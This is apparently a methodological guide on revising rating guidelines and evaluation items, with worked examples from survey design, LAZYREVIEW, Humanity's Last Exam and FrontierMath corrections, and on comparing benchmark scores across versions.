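| Group 1 | Yes | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Group 2 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Group 3 | No | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Group 4 | No | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Group 5 | No | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Group 6 | No | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The guideline from Group 1, which had reached the target, produced the lowest average agreement among workers (0.22), while the guideline from Group 4, which had not, produced the highest (0.52). With only six pairs, this could be chance, and online workers may have been less careful than researchers who had co-written the study. Still, the result gives designers little reason to think that a guideline is good because the team that wrote it agrees well.

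A team's agreement can rise without its guideline improving, because raters remember more than they write down. Suppose three raters who meet every week decide that fictional violence is harmless unless it includes a working method. After they apply this rule to hundreds of stories over a month, their kappa has risen, and the rule seems so obvious that nobody thinks to add it to the guideline. A rater who joins in the second month reads "Mark a response as harmful if it explains how to injure another person" and marks a sword fight as harmful. The supervisor corrects the newcomer and kappa recovers, but the rule is still missing from the guideline. This could continue for years, with each new rater having to learn the rule from a colleague.

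Lee and colleagues recommend recording every discussion, or keeping detailed notes, so that outsiders can see which rules a team adopted and judge whether they were sensible. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) goes further and forbids raters to introduce personal rules once the real work has begun. Raters may resolve routine disagreements themselves if they write down their reasons. A project lead or an outside expert decides disputes about the main concepts, and the decision goes into a file of difficult cases. Every label must also be traceable to the guideline version the rater used.

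Raters may not notice that they have made a personal rule, so a ban on such rules is hard to enforce. The file of difficult cases is probably more useful. At the end of each week, the designer can add to the guideline any decisions in the file that a newcomer would have got wrong.

### Trying the guideline on people who missed the discussion

New raters are a better test of a revised guideline than the people who helped revise it because, like the labellers in *Judgment Sieve*, they have only the text.

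Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *LAZYREVIEW*. They studied "lazy thinking" in reviews of language technology papers, where a reviewer dismisses a paper for superficial reasons, such as calling the results "not novel" without citing any earlier work. Two doctoral students sorted passages from reviews into categories of lazy thinking over three rounds, with changes to the guideline before the second and third. Doctoral students who had not helped to develop the guideline then labelled the same passages.

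| Round | Guideline | Passages | Kappa, original raters | Kappa, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The existing conference guideline | First 50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Longer descriptions, clearer category names and two extra categories | The same 50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 | The round 2 text plus labelled examples | 50 new ones | 0.52 | 0.48 |

In the first round, the original raters usually agreed on which passages were unproblematic, but they struggled to name the kind of laziness in the rest and reported low confidence. This showed the researchers that they needed to work on the boundaries between categories. Some changes were very small. For instance, after the researchers added "Writing Style" to the name of the category "The paper has language errors" and left its description unchanged, the raters agreed more often about that category.

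The most useful result is that the new raters scored 0.48, almost as high as the original pair. If the original pair had improved only through private understandings, the new raters would have stayed near 0.32.

The design still leaves some doubt about what caused the rise. The new raters' gain in the second round was only 0.04, which is very little on 50 passages. The third round used different passages, which may have been easier to classify. The new raters also appear to have worked through all three rounds, so they could have improved with practice. Purkayastha and colleagues could have ruled out both explanations by giving each version of the guideline to a separate group of newcomers and having every group label the same passages.

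Examples in rating guidelines need as much care as the rules. The example for the category "The results are not surprising" comes from a review that also complains about a lack of technical novelty, even though "The results are not novel" is a separate category. The researchers highlighted the relevant part of each example, but a rater who overlooked the highlighting could learn the wrong distinction.

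A designer who wants to test the revised harm guideline could recruit eight raters who attended neither debriefing and randomly give half of them the old text and half the new. All eight label the same fresh responses without a supervisor's help. The designer labels the responses beforehand, because raters who agree with each other may still disagree with the designer, and keeps those labels hidden from the raters. Many of the responses should be borderline, since raters will label an obviously harmless one, such as a pancake recipe, the same way under either text.

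The test should also include responses that the revision was not meant to affect. Suppose a nurse asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the response gives the correct dose. Under the old text, some raters would have accepted this because nurses need to know. Under the new text, raters must ignore what the user seems to want, so all four raters in that half mark the response as harmful. They agree perfectly, but the filter would now block information that keeps patients safe. The designer can raise this new problem at the next debriefing.

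### Disagreements to record

After a few revisions, many of the remaining disputes may come from raters' values. People who understand a rule can still disagree about whether a joke about religion is offensive. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Noise to Nuance* that researchers often treat such disagreement as noise and overlook what they could learn from it.

A stricter rule would remove the disagreement. If raters are told to "Mark a joke as offensive if it names a sacred figure", they will agree almost every time, but the designer can no longer learn from their ratings which jokes offend people.

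Raters may disagree because they hold different values or because they read the instructions differently, and it is not always obvious which. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, by Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, explores vicarious annotation, in which raters also predict how other people would label an item. Suppose five of ten raters mark a joke as offensive. If the other five correctly predict that religious readers would object, all ten have probably understood the question and differ in how much the joke bothers them. If they are surprised, and explain that they thought the rule covered only slurs, the designer should fix the rule. The technique works less well when raters have mistaken ideas about the other group, so a discussion leader should ask for reasons as well as predictions.

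Once the designer decides that a disagreement reflects values, the dataset should keep each rater's label, because the total alone can mislead. Suppose five of ten raters find each of two jokes offensive. The five who object to the first joke are all religious, and the other five are not. Opinion on the second joke is divided within both groups. A company that sees only "50% offensive" would treat the jokes alike, although the first is likely to alienate most of its religious users. To distinguish the two cases, the designer needs some information about the raters' backgrounds, which raters should be free to withhold. The designer should also save the labels raters gave before any discussion.

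Some products need a single answer, because a chatbot either tells the joke or doesn't. The designer can then write the rule openly as company policy and add a second question that asks for the rater's own opinion. The first label shows whether the chatbot followed the policy, and answers to the second question show how many people dislike the result.

Designers can also change whose view they ask about. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues told raters to set aside their own opinions and consider what a comment's author felt and intended. This makes political disagreement less of an obstacle, because a rater can recognise respect in a comment they think is wrong. The labels then depend on how well raters read strangers' intentions, and the researchers accept that raters will sometimes misread them.

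### Language models as guideline editors

Language models can now carry out several steps of the revision cycle. Papernotes' *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* summarises a 2026 method in which models both label documents and edit the guideline. The method starts with a dataset that people have already labelled and the guideline they used. One model labels ten documents by the guideline. The system compares its labels with the human ones, counts anything short of an exact match as an error, and looks for the most common kinds of error. Another model, acting as a moderator, explains these errors, the system uses the explanations to refine the guideline, and the process repeats.

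For example, a guideline might tell raters to mark the names of diseases in medical texts. The model marks "severe asthma" where the human raters marked only "asthma". After several such errors, the moderator could propose a rule to leave out words that describe severity. The human raters may have followed that rule for years without writing it down. A model that compares labels with instructions could therefore help a team find its unwritten conventions.

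The labels give the model no evidence of whether a convention was good. If raters had always preferred longer answers because they misunderstood the designer, the moderator would turn that misunderstanding into a clear written rule. The method also needs trusted human labels, which a new project doesn't have. With only ten documents, a rule could fit them all and fail on others, so the designer should check every proposed rule against documents the moderator has not seen.

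Models have one advantage over people as test readers because they don't improve with practice unless someone trains them or shows them their earlier work. Purkayastha and colleagues gave seven small open models the guidelines from their first two rounds and had them classify the same 50 passages. By the stricter of two scoring methods, six of the seven matched the human labels more often with the revised guidelines when they saw only the passage, and the seventh did equally well with both versions. One version of Llama improved from 12.2% to 22.2%, while the best model rose only from 35.3% to 37.6%. Practice cannot explain these gains, but the human labels came from the people who had developed the guidelines, so the gains partly reflect closer agreement with those people.

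The researchers then trained a model on their human labels and had it classify 1,276 more passages. One of the human raters checked 100 of these and agreed with the model at a kappa of 0.56, higher than the 0.48 the new raters reached with one another. The model had learned from the original raters' labels and may have picked up habits they never wrote down, so the higher kappa doesn't mean it applied the guideline better than the new raters did.

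Anyone reporting improved agreement should say who or what did the labelling. Two copies of the same model may agree because they had the same training, regardless of the guideline. A model that more often matches existing human labels has learned to reproduce an earlier team's decisions. Neither result shows that two people would read the revised guideline the same way. A designer can have models try twenty drafts of a rule in an afternoon and discard the worst, but should still give the best two or three to raters who have never seen any of them.

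## How should items be revised, and how can one tell that the revision helped?

Reports about evaluation items are often easier to check than reports about rating guidelines, because an item has an answer key. If a rater says that the item "At what temperature does water boil?" rejects correct answers, the designer can enter "212 degrees Fahrenheit" and see whether the scoring program marks it wrong. The designer should try to reproduce every reported problem before changing anything, since some reports will concern an older version of the item or a fault in the rating software.

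If the designer can't reproduce a problem alone, two or three people who haven't heard the complaint can work through the item aloud. Reproducing a problem reported by a red-teamer may take many attempts, because a fault that depends on the model's reply may appear in only one conversation in 20. Reports that nobody can reproduce should stay on file, because the next group may raise the same problem with a better example.

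The designer then judges how much damage the fault does. This depends on whether the fault can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, or a wrong answer to be marked right, and on how many other items share it. The number of complaints is a poor guide to severity because it mostly reflects how easy a fault is to see. All twelve raters may mention a misspelling that affects no scores, while only one notices that the answer key for a drug question gives ten times the correct dose, so that every system with the right answer fails.

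The designer can keep the item, repair it, drop it or mark it as uncertain. Repair makes sense when the designer can fix the fault without changing what the item tests. An item is uncertain if qualified people dispute its answer or nobody qualified has checked it. It stays in the file but doesn't count toward the score until a specialist can settle it. This invented log has one item of each kind.

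| Item and key | Report | Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At what temperature does water boil?" Key: 100 | Three raters say it rejects correct answers | The program rejects "212 degrees Fahrenheit", which appears in 9 of 60 saved answers | Repair: add "in degrees Celsius, at sea level" | The item still tests the same fact |
| "What is 17 × 24?" Key: 408 | Eleven raters find it tedious to check | The key is right and the wording is clear | Keep | The item is meant to test arithmetic |
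| "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" Key: a name | One rater says the key is out of date | The person named has left office | Drop | A new name would also go out of date, and adding a year would make it a history question |
| "Which drug should this patient try first?" Key: a drug | One rater, a nurse, says that advice differs between countries | Two doctors disagree about the key | Uncertain | A specialist needs to say whether one answer is correct everywhere |

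The multiplication item stayed despite eleven complaints, while one report was enough to remove the question about Japan. The designer should also follow up the boiling-water entry by searching for other items that leave out the unit. Each entry needs a date and a version number. The designer should record the decision before calculating its effect on scores, because people find it easier to call an item faulty when removing it helps a system they favour.

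### A question about doctor visits

The history of one survey question shows how designers can combine complaints with measurements. From 1969 to 1979, interviewers for the US National Health Interview Survey asked three questions about visits to doctors in the past two weeks: how often a person had seen a medical doctor, whether anyone in the family had gone to a doctor's office or clinic for things like shots or X-rays, and whether anyone had got medical advice from a doctor by telephone.

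Analysts at the National Center for Health Statistics, which designed the survey, counted as a visit any consultation with a physician, in person or by telephone, for examination, diagnosis, treatment or advice. They also counted care from a nurse or assistant under the physician's supervision. They suspected that respondents used a narrower definition and were leaving out psychiatrists, physicians' assistants and calls about test results.

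For the first phase of testing, the designers put the whole definition into the questions. A 51-word introduction listed several kinds of specialist, and four questions followed. Observers at this informal trial reported that this version was much too wordy. Respondents often interrupted the introduction to answer "No", then became irritated when the interviewer asked the questions anyway.

For the second phase, the designers cut the introduction to 15 words and spread the definition over the questions that followed. They removed a question about types of treatment and specified which telephone calls to include. They then ran a national split-sample test, giving one group of households the old questionnaire and another the new one. The new questions produced the pattern of reports the designers wanted.

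Observers also accompanied at least one interviewer in each of 12 regions, for about 12 to 16 interviews each. Every regional office held a debriefing, and every interviewer and supervisor filled in a long evaluation form. Observers still considered the questions too wordy. Respondents still answered "No" to the introduction, and they answered the telephone question before the interviewer reached the final instruction, which was to include calls for prescriptions or test results.

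If the designers had relied only on the complaints, they might have cut the definition until people began leaving out visits again, but the statistics alone would have given them no reason to change questions that people kept interrupting. They kept the structure and rearranged the words. In the third phase, another informal trial, the telephone question asked about "any medical advice, prescriptions or test results over the PHONE", so respondents heard the full list before they could answer. The designers also added "or some other place" to the list of places where someone might get care.

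After this trial, observers and interviewers agreed that the questions were still longer than necessary, and the designers trimmed them again for the version that became standard in 1982. Its introduction grew slightly, to 18 words, because it now stated the two-week period, so the first question could refer to "those 2 weeks".

The evidence for these revisions has gaps. The split-sample test compared how people answered, not how often they had actually seen a doctor. The designers suspected that people were leaving out visits, so they would welcome additional reports, but a respondent who hears a long list of examples may also include a visit from three weeks ago. Comparing the answers with medical records would have helped settle this. The observers watched only interviews that used the new questionnaire, so they could not tell whether the old one had irritated people just as much. The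 last two rounds of changes came after the formal comparison and rested on observation alone, which was probably enough for moving a few phrases.

### Split-sample tests for AI instruments

A designer can test a rating guideline the same way, ideally with new raters, but small samples make the result hard to interpret. Suppose 60 of 100 raters using the old text label a difficult response as the designer intended, and 75 of another 100 do so using the new text. The improvement is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28. With only 25 raters per group, similar percentages would give an interval from about −11 to 41, so the new text might be worse than the old.

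A revised evaluation item is easier to test than a revised question for people, who can't answer the second version as if they hadn't heard the first. An AI system can answer each version in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other, so the designer can compare the same system's answers directly. The designer repeats each version several times because the answers may vary.

A higher score doesn't prove that a revision helped, since scores also rise when a question gives away its answer. The designer should predict which answers will change. After adding "in degrees Celsius" to the boiling-water question, answers in Fahrenheit should disappear, but a system that answers 90 degrees Celsius should still fail. If the designer had instead written "Does water boil at 100 degrees Celsius?", a system that always answers yes could pass.

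### Sorting the questions in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across many subjects, which AI companies often cite to show what their models can do. After several people pointed out errors in it, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted all the questions in two stages.

Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately. Several AI models each attempted every question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then reviewed this evidence and approved only questions that raised no serious doubt. This left 668 questions (27%) that needed no change.

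In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, working from the question to the solution and then to the answer. Their repairs could not change what a question tested. Internal experts chose or combined the proposals, with as few edits as possible, and produced 1,143 repaired questions (46%). The other 689 (28%) remained uncertain. Each has labels for the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who could resolve it.

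Some repairs were clear-cut. For example, the experts replaced the molecular masses that made a chemistry problem impossible with consistent values. The repair to a computer science question was more debatable. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model suggests words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asked what fraction of the suggestions the larger model would accept if the two models were identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two may run slightly different calculations on the hardware and round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, the theoretical value. They classified the fault as an error in the answer and explanation, but an engineer could still defend the old answer unless the question said to ignore rounding.

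The researchers tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after these repairs. The table shows seven of the models, and its last two columns cover only items where the researchers had changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
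| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

All seven models scored higher after the repairs. Their order on the whole exam stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's gap behind Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam was about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions, which suggests that the repairs affected scoring in roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the explanation, which the scoring program doesn't use.

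The models also did surprisingly well on the repaired questions. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them after the repairs but, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% on the rest. This may be because experts and models can most easily find a wrong key when the question isn't too hard for them. The rest also include uncertain questions, some of which may have wrong keys. A more worrying possibility is that the repairs moved some keys towards the models' answers, because the researchers used models' attempts as evidence and sometimes as suggestions for repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but ruling this out would require other experts to solve a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen model in the table, but that model gained less than most.

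Models' stated confidence may help designers find faults in items. Repairing faulty questions raised models' average stated confidence by about 2 to 11 percentage points, so unusually low confidence can be a sign that a question is missing information. If a model repeatedly fails an item while remaining confident, the answer key may be wrong.

Anyone who uses only the approved and repaired questions should also check which subjects are left. The researchers limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually agree on a correct answer. Most of the engineering and humanities questions that failed the first stage stayed uncertain. Leaving them out makes the exam cleaner but narrower, with a larger share of mathematics and less history.

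### Correcting FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI made FrontierMath from unpublished mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and other mathematicians reviewed every problem. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later gave the original estimate as 7% and assumed 10% to be cautious. These errors included fatal ambiguities in the problem, wrong answer keys and faulty scoring programs.

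The true error rate was far higher. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), explains that Epoch AI began the review after OpenAI noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then rechecked one by one.

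The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The rate was similar in Tier 4, the hardest group, where it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

The early reviewers estimated that 5% of the problems were faulty, but the second reviewers found that at least 42% were. Bad luck in sampling can't plausibly explain the difference. At a rate of 42%, a random sample of 40 problems would have contained about 17 faulty ones, compared with two at a rate of 5%. The early reviewers must have missed most of the errors in the problems they checked. That is understandable, because a proper check can take days and the later reviewers had stronger models to help them, as with SWE-bench Verified.

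Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the new version of FrontierMath but that scores were "higher across the board". Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Earlier that year, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported record scores of 50% and 38% on the old version. The 50-point difference on Tier 4 does not measure model improvement alone, because the newer model was also tested on a corrected version.

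Within three months, the corrected Tier 4 was so easy for the best models that it could not distinguish them. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. It also solved the only problem that no model had solved before. QbitAI reports that Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, 14 months after it launched with a best score of about 5%.

The old version could have hidden this. If the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had all been impossible, no model could have scored more than 31 out of 50, or 62%. Scores would have levelled off there, and people could easily have mistaken the test's limit for the models' limit. A faulty problem is not always impossible, though, because some models may guess what its writer intended.

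### Comparing scores before and after a correction

Suppose a test has 200 items, 20 of which nobody can solve from the information given. Model A solves 150 of the other 180, so it scores 75%. If the designer removes the 20 faulty items, its score rises to 150 out of 180, or 83%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Model B solves 144 of the sound items. It also passes eight of the faulty ones because it has memorised the expected answers, which leaked onto the internet. It scores 152 out of 200 (76%) on the old test and 144 out of 180 (80%) on the new one.

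| | Old test (200 items) | New test (180 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 83% |
| Model B | 76% | 80% |

Model B leads on the old test and Model A leads on the new one. Suppose a company tests only Model B on the new version and copies Model A's score from an old table. Model B then appears to lead by five points, 80% to 75%, although it solves six fewer of the sound items than Model A. Evaluation reports should therefore give the test's version number with every score, and a table that ranks models should use scores from only one version.

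Whether designers need to run the models again depends on what they changed. If they only removed items, they can recalculate the scores from saved results. If they corrected the answer key or the scoring program, they can regrade the saved answers. If they changed the wording of a question, they need to run each model on the new version, because the saved answers were given to the old one.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two kinds of correction made in January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the old answers and credited GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Another had a faulty statement, so models had to attempt it again, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

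To save effort, Epoch AI reran the second problem only with models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so one more correct answer would add about 2 points to a model's score. A model that had solved four (8.3%) might have risen to 10.4%, but Epoch AI did not rerun it. The shortcut was reasonable because weak models seldom solve such problems, but it could slightly widen the gap between strong and weak models. It would be a worse choice for a designer who had repaired 50 problems instead of one.

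Epoch AI also corrected the wording of a public problem. The answer key matched only the question the writer had meant to ask, but several models had correctly answered the question as written. Epoch AI didn't change those models' scores because the public problems are only examples. In a real ranking, the designer would have to run the models on the corrected wording, because correctly answering the original version doesn't show that a model could solve the intended problem.

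Changes to the test conditions matter as well. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text models could use on each problem tenfold because more models were reaching it. It issued a new version number and reran a selection of recent, strong models. A model that had previously reached the limit might now finish its solution, even though the problems had not changed.

### Why checking only failed items raises scores

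A designer with little time may review only the items a model failed. Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, this review finds answer keys that reject correct answers but misses keys that accept wrong ones.

Suppose a model truly solves 150 of 200 items. Overly strict keys mark 12 of its correct answers wrong, and overly lenient keys mark 12 of its wrong answers correct. These errors cancel out, so the model receives its true score of 150, or 75%. The designer then examines only the 50 items marked wrong and corrects the 12 strict keys. The score rises to 162, or 81%, which is less accurate than the old score even though every correction was justified.

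Checking only one model's failures can also distort rankings. A second model may have failed 12 other items, which the first model passed, because their answer keys were too strict. If nobody examines those failures, the second model gets no credit for its correct answers. A company that reports errors only where its own model failed can therefore gain an advantage even if all its reports are accurate. Epoch AI reduced this risk by following up OpenAI's discovery with its own audit, which used models from two competing companies to look for errors.

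The best remedy is to check every item, as Zhai and colleagues did. If that would take too long, the designer can check all the failures and a random sample of the passes. In the example, 12 of the 150 passes (8%) are undeserved, so a sample of 50 would contain about four. If the designer finds even one or two, the score of 81% is probably too high. If the designer finds four, they can estimate that about 12 of the 150 passes are undeserved and report an adjusted score of around 75%, with a wide margin of error, until someone has time to check the rest.
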